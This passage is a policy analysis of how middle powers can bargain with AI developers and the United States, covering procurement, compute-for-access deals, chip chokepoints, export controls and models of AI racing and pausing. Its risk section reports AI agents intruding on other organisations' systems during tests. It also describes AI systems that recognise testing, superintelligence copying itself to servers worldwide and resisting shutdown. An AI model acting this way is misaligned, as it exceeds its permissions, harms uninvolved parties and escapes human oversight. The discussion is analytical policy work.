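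The mapping does not cover taxes, equity stakes or data-centre deals, and it records what documents require, not what companies do. Some of the weaker rules may be more effective than they look. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Such rules put pressure on developers through their customers, but only if those customers can switch to another supplier.

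### Procurement and equity stakes

Governments buy a lot of software and can put their demands into contracts without passing a law. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before a generative AI system goes into use and after a major model update. In Australia, New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting. A supplier that rejects these terms loses only the government's business, so the government's leverage depends on how much it buys.

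Contracts can also make it easier to leave a supplier. Leicht suggests that countries build or buy their own software to connect important applications to AI models, so they can replace one model with another. This is easiest at the beginning, before an agency has built its work around one supplier.

A country can get part of a company's profit by owning shares in it instead of taxing it. Britain's Sovereign AI unit works like a venture capital firm and has invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, according to Bennett School (2026). Washington has less reason to retaliate against a country for owning shares than for taxing profits. But a government that buys shares at the market price has already paid for the profits that investors expect, so it gains only if the company does better than expected. Shares are therefore a kind of insurance, because they would pay most if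 AI companies captured far more of the world's income than people now expect.

Buying shares is unlikely to give a country control of these firms. Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, notes that the chip designer Nvidia is worth slightly less than Germany's annual output and slightly more than Japan's. A 5% stake would therefore cost Japan more than 5% of a year's output, and Japan still could not overrule the other shareholders or an American export order.

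### Sites and electricity in return for access

AI companies need places to build data centres and electricity to run them. Leicht proposes that middle powers offer both in return for guaranteed access to AI, which he calls "compute for access". The government would negotiate one long-term agreement with a developer that covers the government's own use of AI and sets the conditions for contracts with local companies. He considers this more reliable than ordinary subscriptions, where the developer can change its prices and products at will.

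Leicht separates three risks that such an agreement should address:

- **Higher prices.** The supplier raises its rates or stops offering its best model. The remedy is competition, so a data-centre deal should not tie the country to one developer's models.
- **Rationing.** The supplier diverts scarce chips to its own research or to customers at home. A country can spread its purchases among several suppliers and locations, or build some compute of its own.
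- **A complete cut-off.** No affordable policy removes this risk. A country can still run its most sensitive systems in secure data centres at home, and allies can keep a weaker developer such as Mistral alive as a shared fallback.

Offering a developer discounted electricity in exchange for access to its AI can be expensive. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so a discount of €20 per megawatt-hour costs the host country about €175 million a year. That may be a poor bargain if the developer would have sold access anyway. The offer is worth most when the developer cannot get enough electricity at home and few other countries can supply it.

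The host also has to make the promise last. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power shifts to the host country once a foreign company has built a mine, because the company cannot move it. A data centre gives the host less bargaining power, because its chips become outdated within a few years and the developer controls the models that run on them. The host could cut off the electricity, but it could not run the models without the developer. It could, however, make the discount end automatically if the developer stopped providing access.

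Even a perfect contract with the developer would not bind the US government, which could issue another order like that of June 2026. Agreements that include the US government can stall, as the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States had by the time Leicht wrote. He considers that deal perhaps the closest example of what he wants.

### Why the leverage may shrink

At first, automation can make a country more valuable to AI companies, because employers spend on AI part of what they used to spend on wages. But the country's dependence on those companies may grow faster than its value to them. Suppose a developer sells €1 billion of services in a country and earns €300 million, while the country would lose €500 million if the service stopped. Ten years later, the developer sells €10 billion and earns €3 billion. By then, employers have dismissed the people who knew how to do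 the work, and an interruption would cost the country €30 billion. The country's potential loss has grown 60-fold, while the developer's has grown tenfold.

Using AI in public services adds to this dependence. A government cannot easily threaten to expel a company whose AI collects its taxes and schedules its hospital operations, as it could with the supplier of a writing assistant.

Later, the market may shrink. If displaced workers do not find comparable jobs, they buy less, and the businesses that serve them need less AI. Suppose sales fall from €10 billion to €4 billion, leaving the developer €1.2 billion in profit before local costs. A 5% levy on sales takes €200 million, and if complying with other local rules costs €1 billion a year, the developer makes no profit. It would then leave the market over terms it accepted easily when sales were higher.

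Leicht advises countries to negotiate as early as they can, because the terms will get worse as AI becomes more important. This is good advice if dependence grows as in the example, but it might not. AI systems may make switching cheaper by rewriting a company's software to work with a different model. Strong competition between developers would also limit what any of them could demand.

### Leicht and Caffarra on deeper integration

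Leicht thinks middle powers should respond by making American developers depend on them too. Germany and Japan lack frontier models but have factories, industrial data and engineers. He argues that if AI makes all industrial output more valuable, an ally with a lot of industry adds more to American power than one with little, so the United States would have a reason to keep that ally supplied. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he adds that it is easier to persuade German voters to support this strategy than an attempt to build frontier models, because it asks the country to do what it already does well.

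Germany took a step in this direction in October 2026, when its government signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia on AI models for industry (Daws, 2026, *Germany and NVIDIA sign industrial AI declaration in Berlin*). The declaration does not commit either side to much, so it is not yet evidence of how integration works.

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European-owned digital infrastructure, thinks the plan would deepen Europe's dependence. She argues in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026) that each side's share of the gains depends on what it could do without the other. Once a manufacturer has built its factory around one model, it has no alternative, while the developer has learned the manufacturer's processes, prices and trade secrets. Long-term contracts offer little protection because circumstances change and the contracts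 are hard to enforce. She gives the example of app stores, which needed apps but could set the terms because there were two stores and two million apps.

A simple bargaining model shows where the two disagree. Suppose a manufacturer and a developer create some value together. Each first receives its fallback, which is what it could earn without the other, and they split the rest equally.

| Arrangement | Total value | Manufacturer's fallback | Developer's fallback | Manufacturer receives |
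|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light use of AI, easy to switch | 70 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| Deep integration, only the manufacturer is locked in | 100 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Deep integration, both are locked in | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Deep integration, manufacturer can still switch | 100 | 30 | 20 | 55 |

With these invented numbers, integration always creates more value, but the manufacturer ends up poorer if it alone is locked in. Caffarra expects that result. Leicht expects the developer to become dependent too, writing that allies with manufacturing capacity can "gain leverage over America’s AI industry in return" (quoted in Caffarra 2026, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*).

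Both could be right about different industries. The app-store comparison fits a maker of ordinary metal parts, which a developer could replace with a thousand others, but it fits less well for one of the two or three companies in the world that can make an essential machine. Most manufacturers are closer to the parts maker, so a country should not assume that all its industry gives it leverage.

Caffarra's alternative is for Europe to build its own compute and use open-weight models, including Chinese ones. This preserves a fallback, but the country would have to pay for it and accept somewhat weaker AI. Leicht also considers options beyond integration. Besides the shared fallback developer, he has explored in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* whether democracies could attract an American AI company by offering it better conditions than its own government does. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*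 (2026) takes a position between the two. It describes industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers but argues that they should keep enough choice and portability to avoid subordination, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

Evidence on how hard it is to switch AI models would help most to settle the dispute. A manufacturer that has integrated one developer's model could run a production line on a rival's model and measure the time, cost and lost output. Caffarra's main objection would be much weaker if the switch took a week, but the manufacturer would have little bargaining power if it took two years. The same trial with an open-weight model would show whether Caffarra's alternative is good enough for factory work.

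Contract renewals would show who captures the gains. If deeply integrated customers paid more than new customers for the same service, or if their profit margins fell while the developer's rose, that would support Caffarra's view. Leicht's case would be stronger if developers offered integrated customers better terms to keep them, and stronger still if Washington exempted countries with integrated industries the next time it restricted access. The June 2026 order exempted no ally, but hardly any factory abroad was yet important enough to an American developer to make that a fair test.

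## Leverage over the states that lead in AI

The US government can overrule any bargain with an AI company, so a country that wants secure access also needs something that the US government wants. A few countries make machines, parts or materials that advanced AI chips require. Others can offer military bases, money, electricity or support against China. Threatening to withdraw any of these often gives a country less leverage than it first appears, because the United States can look for substitutes and can retaliate.

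### Who holds each step of chip production

An American company such as Nvidia designs an AI chip with American software. TSMC in Taiwan prints the design onto silicon with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, then joins the chip to memory that usually comes from South Korea. Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and buyers cannot quickly replace those suppliers. oiip's *The Great AI Game* contrasts them with oil, which a buyer can get from many countries.

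| Step | Main holder | Share | Rough time for the United States to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | 100% | 10 years |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | Taiwan | More than 90% | 3–6 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | 83% | 2–4 years |
| Photoresists | Japan | About 90% | 1–3 years |

The replacement times are estimates, and AI that speeds up engineering could shorten all of them.

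**Lithography.** The Dutch company ASML makes all extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each one fires a laser at droplets of tin to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which German mirrors direct onto the silicon. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometre light and draw coarser patterns. ASML and Japan's Nikon both sell the most capable DUV machines. Dylan reports in *Challenges to Chokepoints* that ASML builds about 70 EUV machines a year and that the technology cost tens of billions of dollars to develop. ASML began investing in EUV in the 1990s, but chipmakers did not use it for mass production until 2019. An American competitor would have a head start, because ASML's own subsidiary makes the light source in San Diego. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* expects leading states to build domestic supply chains in "a handful of years", which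 looks optimistic for EUV unless AI does much of the development.

**Fabrication.** TSMC earned a record 72.5% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips above 90%. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026) expects Arizona's output to grow by 80% in 2026, but TSMC's most advanced process will not arrive there until 2028, about three years after Taiwan got it. Intel offers the United States a partial substitute.

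**Memory.** High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean companies SK hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of high-bandwidth memory revenue, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026). Without South Korea, AI chip makers would have to share Micron's output, and their production might fall by about four fifths once they had used up their stocks of memory.

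**Materials.** Open Signal names specialty gases and photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon, as Japan's strongest positions. Industry estimates usually put Japanese companies' share of photoresist sales at about 90%. But buyers may still be able to replace a dominant supplier quickly. In 2019 Japan tightened exports of photoresists and two other materials to South Korea in a dispute over wartime labour. Korean companies bought from Japanese-owned plants elsewhere and developed their own suppliers, and their chip factories kept running.

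Cutting off memory or finished chips would hurt American companies within weeks or months. Cutting off new EUV machines would hardly be noticeable at first, because the machines already in factories would keep working, though they would fail sooner if ASML also stopped servicing them. The Netherlands would also have trouble aiming such a ban at American companies, because most EUV machines go to Taiwan and South Korea. It would have to cut off Taiwan, which has done it no harm, to stop production for Nvidia.

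### What a threat is worth

A threat to withhold something has a simple measure:

value of the threat = monthly harm × months needed to find a substitute

Suppose denial does the target 10 units of harm a month and a substitute takes 36 months to prepare. The threat then amounts to 360 units of harm. If the target has already spent 24 months preparing substitutes, only 12 months remain and the threat falls to 120. Now suppose that meeting the holder's demand would do the target 150 units of harm. The target should agree if it has not prepared, because refusing would harm it more, and refuse if it has.

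Retaliation can force the holder to stop before the target finds a substitute. Suppose the holder would gain 100 from a successful demand and loses 5 a month to retaliation. It has no reason to hold out for longer than 20 months. A target that loses 10 a month would therefore lose at most 200 by refusing, which is still more than the 150 it would lose by complying. But if the holder loses 10 a month to retaliation, it can last only 10 months. The target would then lose at most 100 by refusing, so it will refuse even if it has made no preparations.

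The real quantities are uncertain, and the monthly harm would change as stocks ran out. But the measure shows why a large market share alone is weak evidence of leverage. Dylan reaches a similar conclusion and gives three conditions for leverage: the leading power cannot easily replace the asset, it would lose more than the holder, and the holder can withstand escalation for long enough.

The United States can escalate by imposing tariffs, as it did on Canada, or by suspending intelligence sharing, as it did with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. It can also refuse to sell advanced chips, which would leave a country unable to expand its data centres. South Korea is also exposed because Samsung and SK hynix have large factories in China that use American equipment. In August 2025 the United States withdrew the companies' standing permission to supply those factories, and later replaced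 it with yearly approvals.

American control over components may be the greatest danger for the Netherlands. The foreign direct product rule lets the US Commerce Department restrict goods made abroad if their makers used American technology or software. ASML's machines contain American light sources and chips, and the company makes its EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. If the Dutch stopped ASML from selling to American customers, Washington could respond by stopping it from selling to almost anyone. The Dutch economy is also roughly one twenty-fifth the size of the American one, so losing the same amount of money would hurt it proportionally more.

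### What happened when Washington pressed the Dutch

From 2022 to 2024 the Dutch and American governments negotiated over exports of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior officials from both sides. They mostly agreed that the Dutch would not have acted when they did without American pressure. The Netherlands restricted exports of ASML's best DUV machines in June 2023. That October, Washington applied its own rules to some older models, and the Dutch adopted matching rules a year later.

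The Dutch may have won fewer concessions from Washington than the timing of the export controls suggests. Washington restricted its own toolmakers first, and ASML kept shipping machines to China until January 2024. China's share of its sales doubled in 2023, from 14% to 29%. But Dylan found that the two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and that the Dutch revoked some export licences after the Americans discovered how much ASML was shipping. The amount surprised even the Dutch government, which suggests that a state may host a chokepoint without fully controlling, or even knowing, what the company does.

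The former American officials most often cited the value of the alliance as a reason for not using the foreign direct product rule sooner. Some feared that allies would design American parts out of their products. One described the rule as a "pistol on the table". None mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

Former officials may understate how much a smaller ally constrained them. The Dutch also never openly threatened to withhold ASML's machines, and an explicit threat might have had more effect. Still, the case suggests that American goodwill protected the Dutch more than ASML did.

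That protection is now weaker. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

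The Dutch have responded with diplomacy. Ministers went to Washington twice in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten sought European support (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes the MATCH Act. A former White House official said this version is softer but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Lobbying may have helped to soften the act, though this is a modest result for the only country that makes EUV machines.

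### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

China has used a chokepoint more successfully. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, Ford had to stop production at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets. In late May the United States stopped sales of chip-design software to China, but it resumed them in early July after China agreed to issue licences faster.

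China went further in October 2025. Its new rules would have required a licence for magnets and related products made anywhere in the world if they contained as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. In the truce that followed, China postponed the rules for a year, and the United States cut a tariff and suspended a rule that extended its export bans to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

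These results fit the measure. The monthly harm was high because many products contain magnets. Substitutes arrive slowly because new rare earth mines outside China take about eight years on average. China could also hold out for a long time because rare earths bring it only a few billion dollars a year. ASML's machines, by contrast, support a large part of Dutch industry. A cheap input that many factories need may therefore give more leverage than a famous and expensive one.

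In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control. The chips cost a few cents each, but carmakers could not quickly approve replacements.

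American controls on China aim mainly to slow its progress rather than to win a particular concession. They have partly worked. Rhodium Group finds that TSMC's capacity for its most advanced chips is more than 11 times that of Huawei and SMIC at their best process, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Chinese output further. But the controls also give China a reason to find substitutes. Since mid-2024, sales by China's five largest chip toolmakers have grown by 36% a year, while the Chinese sales of the five leading foreign toolmakers have fallen by 3% a year. China is reducing the time it would need to replace foreign suppliers, but they still have about three quarters of its toolmaking market, so it remains far from independent.

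The US has not applied its export controls consistently either. It allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The December defence bill would ban sales of the newer Blackwell chips for 18 months. If the MATCH Act passes, Rhodium Group thinks China could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, all of which toolmakers need. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which could lose Chinese customers under the act, could then lose Chinese materials as well.

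A smaller country can use a chokepoint against a weaker opponent. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office. Taiwan suspended the limits within two days, after South Africa asked for talks. South Africa had few ways to retaliate, so the case is poor evidence that Taiwan could do the same to the United States.

The June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models did not exempt the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, so any improvement in access to AI that these countries gain from their chokepoints was not visible in this case.

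### The option of turning to China

Davidson of Forethought argues that middle powers have little bargaining power with the United States unless they have an alternative, and that China is the only one. If the United States refused them frontier AI and China offered it, he suggests, they would have little reason to keep sending chips to the United States or supporting it diplomatically. In the extreme case, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Davidson admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider acceptable.

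The United States could eventually make its own lithography machines, which would weaken a threat to withhold ASML's but would not protect it from the harm of China having them. The threat to supply China loses value only as China learns to build equally good machines itself. In a close race, it might be the most valuable threat a supplier could make.

Selling the machines to China would also be hard. American rules on components would cover most of them, so a supplier would have to break the rules or spend years removing American parts. Washington would probably regard the sale as a hostile act. The countries with the most to offer China tend to be those that would risk the most by siding with it. Taiwan could not arm China, which claims the island as its territory, and Japan and South Korea rely on American protection from China or its ally North Korea.

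China may not have enough to offer in return. Its models trail American ones by several months, and its chips are scarce at home. According to Rhodium Group, Huawei's main AI system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power. Rhodium also reports that Huawei's attempts to export small numbers of chips to the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia largely failed because buyers feared an American reaction. The United States has made some trade deals conditional on compliance with its export controls, which it interprets as ruling out Huawei's AI chips.

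A partial turn to Chinese AI is more realistic. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) studies middle powers between the United States and China as "technological swing states". A country such as Brazil or Malaysia can run Chinese open-weight models on its own servers and buy American services for harder work. This holds down prices and gives Washington a reason to make a better offer. Chatham House warns that such a mixture can make American, Chinese and European suppliers all suspicious, especially if it extends to defence. The country also needs engineers who can make the systems work together.

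### Bases, diplomatic support and Gulf money

Military bases take a long time to replace because some locations have no substitute. The United States could not move its bases in Japan to California and still respond as quickly to a war over Taiwan. Radar and intelligence sites in Greenland, Britain and Australia also depend on their location. But a host that closes a base usually gives up protection too. In 2003 Turkey refused to let American troops invade Iraq from its territory. The United States attacked from the south instead, and Turkey lost a large aid package.

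Davidson suggests that middle powers use military and diplomatic help as a reward. If they support American policy abroad, the United States has a reason to keep them strong, including by sharing AI. This carries less risk than a threat, but it only works if the United States would miss their support. An ally that always votes with the United States may find it difficult to get anything in return for its vote.

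The Gulf states offer capital, energy and sites for data centres. The United Arab Emirates used them to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Its money would be fairly easy to replace while investors are eager to finance AI companies, but its electricity may be harder to replace for some years. Rhodium Group expects delays in grid connections, equipment and permits to restrict new American power supply until about 2030, after which new nuclear, geothermal and storage projects could help. Other countries are also competing to host data centres, and announced projects in India alone total almost 20 gigawatts.

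The Emirates also depend on the United States for weapons and for export licences for the chips in those data centres. If the Emirati government threatened to cut off the data centres' electricity, Washington could refuse the next shipment. Both sides therefore have a reason to continue the arrangement, but the Emirates would lose more if the relationship failed.

### Nuclear weapons and a way to disable data centres

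France and Britain have nuclear weapons, which could deter an invasion as long as the arsenals can survive an attack. Using them to stop another country's AI programme would be much harder. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that any nuclear red line for AI would be "both hazy and terminal".

A red line on AI research would be hazy because there is no obvious moment of violation, as there is when tanks cross a border. Suppose France announced that it would not tolerate fully automated AI research in the United States. An American company might automate 60% of its research one year and 80% the next, and French officials would have to decide from incomplete intelligence whether it had gone too far. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would probably notice rapid American progress in time to respond, although a sudden breakthrough could surprise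 it. France and Britain have smaller intelligence services than China, and Britain gets much of its information from the United States.

A nuclear attack, unlike a tariff, cannot be increased in small steps, so if the company crossed the red line slightly, France could either do nothing or start a war that would probably destroy it. The Americans would expect France to do nothing, and could keep moving in small steps. A British threat would be even less believable, because Britain's submarines carry missiles from a stock shared with the United States.

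Davidson still advises middle powers to keep forces that could strike back after an attack. He thinks these forces would strengthen a demand that American superintelligence respect other countries' sovereignty, though he does not propose using them. This is more plausible than a red line on research, because a country that can severely damage a would-be conqueror can bargain for a promise not to be conquered. However, the same weapons will not get its companies access to a better model.

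He also proposes that allies demand "kill switches" on American data centres, an idea he credits to the AI Futures Project. The allies would keep supplying chips and the United States would keep sharing its AI. If the United States broke the agreement, the allies could destroy the data centres. A related idea is to put data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. The aim is to make the agreement last after the United States no longer needs its suppliers.

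The US government would be hard to persuade, because it would have to give foreigners the power to destroy some of its most valuable property and defend this to voters. It might also fear that a hacker, or China, could gain control of the switch. Even if it agreed, allies would need to be sure that it had no hidden data centres and could not remove the devices later. Davidson suggests the idea for a late stage, once governments fully understand what superintelligence could do. By then the United States might no longer need its allies enough to accept.

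### How the levers fare in the three futures

Winter-Levy finds that chokepoints are useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI poses the greatest risk to a middle power's standing. If progress is fast and the frontier premium is large, a supplier may have few other ways to secure access. But fast progress could also help the leader replace its suppliers, so this leverage may run out soonest in the future where it is most valuable.

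| Lever | Dominance future | Automation future | Catastrophe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip chokepoints | Strong during the race, then worth almost nothing | Last longest, and bring income as well as access | Could slow dangerous development if used early |
| Turning to China | Strong while the race is close | Helps mainly to lower prices | Could make the race faster and less safe |
| Bases and diplomatic support | Lose value as the leader needs fewer allies | Change little | Allies could offer them in return for safety measures |
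| Gulf capital and energy | Useful until the leader has enough at home | Provide steady income | Speed up development unless the deal limits it |
| Nuclear weapons | Deter invasion if they survive an attack | Little use in economic disputes | Cannot restrain an AI that nobody controls |

In a catastrophe scenario, a supplier acting alone could delay the leading states, while a coalition might use export controls to enforce an agreement on restraint. None of these measures would help after a loss of control over AI.

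A chokepoint may become more valuable for a while before it loses its value. As AI becomes more important, each month without chips does the leading state more harm, but that state also gets closer to making its own. Suppose the monthly harm starts at 10 and doubles every year, while the time needed to replace the chips starts at 36 months and falls by 12 months every year. Multiplying the two gives the total harm from a cutoff, which is 360 at first, 480 after one or two years, and zero after three.

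In a trade deal announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs. New chip factories in Arizona please Washington and bring in revenue, but each one shortens the time the United States would need to replace Taiwan as a supplier. A public threat to withhold chips would also shorten that time, because it would persuade Washington to pay for substitutes sooner.

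The supplier will not know exactly how far the leader has got, so if it waits for its leverage to peak, it may wait too long. If it bargains early, it can ask for things it would keep after the chokepoint had gone. Chips installed in its own data centres would still work in the fourth year, but a promise of future access would then depend on a state that no longer needed the supplier's machines.

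## Who bears catastrophic risk, and who gains from restraint

Chip factories and access contracts would not protect a country if a developer in California lost control of its AI, or if China bombed an American data centre to stop a superintelligence project. About four in five people live outside the United States and China, so they would be most of the victims of a worldwide catastrophe, but their governments do not decide how much of this risk to take. Leicht says in an interview that countries without frontier models will by default "capture all the risk" and few of the benefits.

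If the leading states stopped or slowed the most dangerous AI work, countries without frontier AI would be safer but would wait longer for any benefits it might bring. Some would be better off overall, and others worse off.

### How the harm reaches bystanders

**Loss of control.** Developers train AI systems by rewarding good behaviour, but Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. They add that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Borders would give little protection from a superintelligence with the wrong goals, since it could copy itself to servers anywhere. It might even offer its code to governments with little to lose, in return for their help.

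Smaller failures have already affected outsiders. This summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test run by OpenAI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that agents operated by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organisations' systems. These incidents provide little evidence about superintelligence, but they show how one company's experiment can harm another that had no part in it.

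**War between leading states.** A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to attack first. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, such an attack is likely if the follower can see the leader's progress and concludes that waiting will weaken its position. Secrecy may not reduce this risk. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would keep pace if it could steal American research, and would have more reason to use force if it could not.

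Writing for IAPS, Oscar Delaney lists what China might do, from cyberattacks and covert sabotage to missile strikes and a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics. He puts the chance that China comes to expect disempowerment at 70%. He gives a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through such attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these guesses imply about a 25% chance that the threat of attack slows AI, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

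Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the programme, and both countries would be reluctant to strike a nuclear-armed rival. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and an AI race would add to the tension over Taiwan.

Countries that stay out of a war could suffer more than one of those fighting it. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about 10% of world output in the first year, with South Korea and Japan losing a larger share than the United States. Countries that host American data centres might become targets. In the worst case, a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated that a full nuclear war between the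 United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, most of them far from the fighting. The death toll from a war with China could be lower, because critics think the study assumes too much smoke and China has fewer warheads than Russia.

**Misuse.** A terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen, which would spread to countries that had no part in developing the AI. Poor countries would probably wait longest for a vaccine. At the end of 2021, about a year after Covid-19 vaccinations began, only around one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Countries without frontier AI can reduce this danger themselves by monitoring for outbreaks and requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They also face a dilemma, because the open-weight models they rely on as a fallback are the hardest to keep from criminals.

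### The risk at which a country prefers restraint

A simple model shows why countries can disagree about restraint even if they agree about the danger. Let *S* be the value to a country of restraint, *V* the value of a race that stays under control, *C* the value of a catastrophe, and *p* the probability that the race ends in one. The expected value of the race is

(1 − p) × V + p × C

Restraint is better when *S* is larger than this, which means when

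p > (V − S) / (V − C)

The numerator is what the country gives up by choosing restraint over a successful race, and the denominator is what it loses if the race fails. With invented values, and *C* set at zero for everyone, four kinds of country come out as follows:

| Country | S | V | Highest risk it accepts | Expected value of a race with 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 100 | 200 | 50% | 140 |
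| Ally that shares some of the gains | 100 | 120 | 17% | 84 |
| Country that the winner would dominate | 100 | 80 | None | 56 |
| Poor country that expects large benefits | 40 | 90 | 56% | 63 |

At a 30% risk of catastrophe, the leader would race and its ally would want it to stop, even though both believe the same forecast. Compared with restraint, racing gains the leader 40 and loses the ally 16. If these values are comparable across countries, three such allies together lose more than the leader gains, but the leader has no reason to take their losses into account.

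The poor country accepts the most risk because restraint leaves it with so little, but this assumes the benefits reach it. If foreign companies kept most of the benefits, leaving it with a *V* of 50, it would accept a risk of only 20%.

The thresholds also depend on *C*. A value of zero means that a catastrophe destroys everything the country has now. Someone who also cares about future generations might set *C* at −1,000, which would lower the leader's threshold from 50% to 8%, the ally's to 2% and the poor country's to 5%.

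The model's largest omission is the option to develop AI later. Suppose a delay reduces the risk from 30% to 10% but also lowers the value of success by a tenth. Success would then be worth 180 to the leader, so waiting would have an expected value of 162, compared with 140 for racing now and 100 for never developing AI. For the poor country, the corresponding values are 73, 63 and 40. Both countries would reject a permanent ban at this level of risk but should support a pause that makes AI this much safer.

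The model also assumes that restraint works everywhere and removes all the risk. If one leading state stopped and the other continued, some of the danger would remain. Countries outside the leading states cannot choose restraint for the world, though *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that these countries begin an agreement without the leading states. A government can use the threshold to decide what to ask for, but not to predict whether it will get it.

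### When two leading states would pause

The leaders' own interests may still favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards ASI or to pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and wins causes none, but it is more likely to lose to a rival that races.

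A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *L* (the paper calls this *C*). Uncertainty about how much capability ASI requires, σ, makes the outcome less predictable. If *P* is a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ, the state pauses alongside a pausing rival when

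L ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and pauses even if its rival races when

L ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

For two equally capable states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

| Conditions | L needed to pause with a pausing rival | L needed to pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
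| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if the loss from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times that value. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. When one state is well ahead, a fourth possibility is that the front-runner pauses while the follower races to overtake it. This happens if the front-runner would win 88% of the time on equal terms and *L* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

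Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters, American polls and the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Hendrix quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Growing public fear is so far weak evidence that the American government would agree to a pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause.

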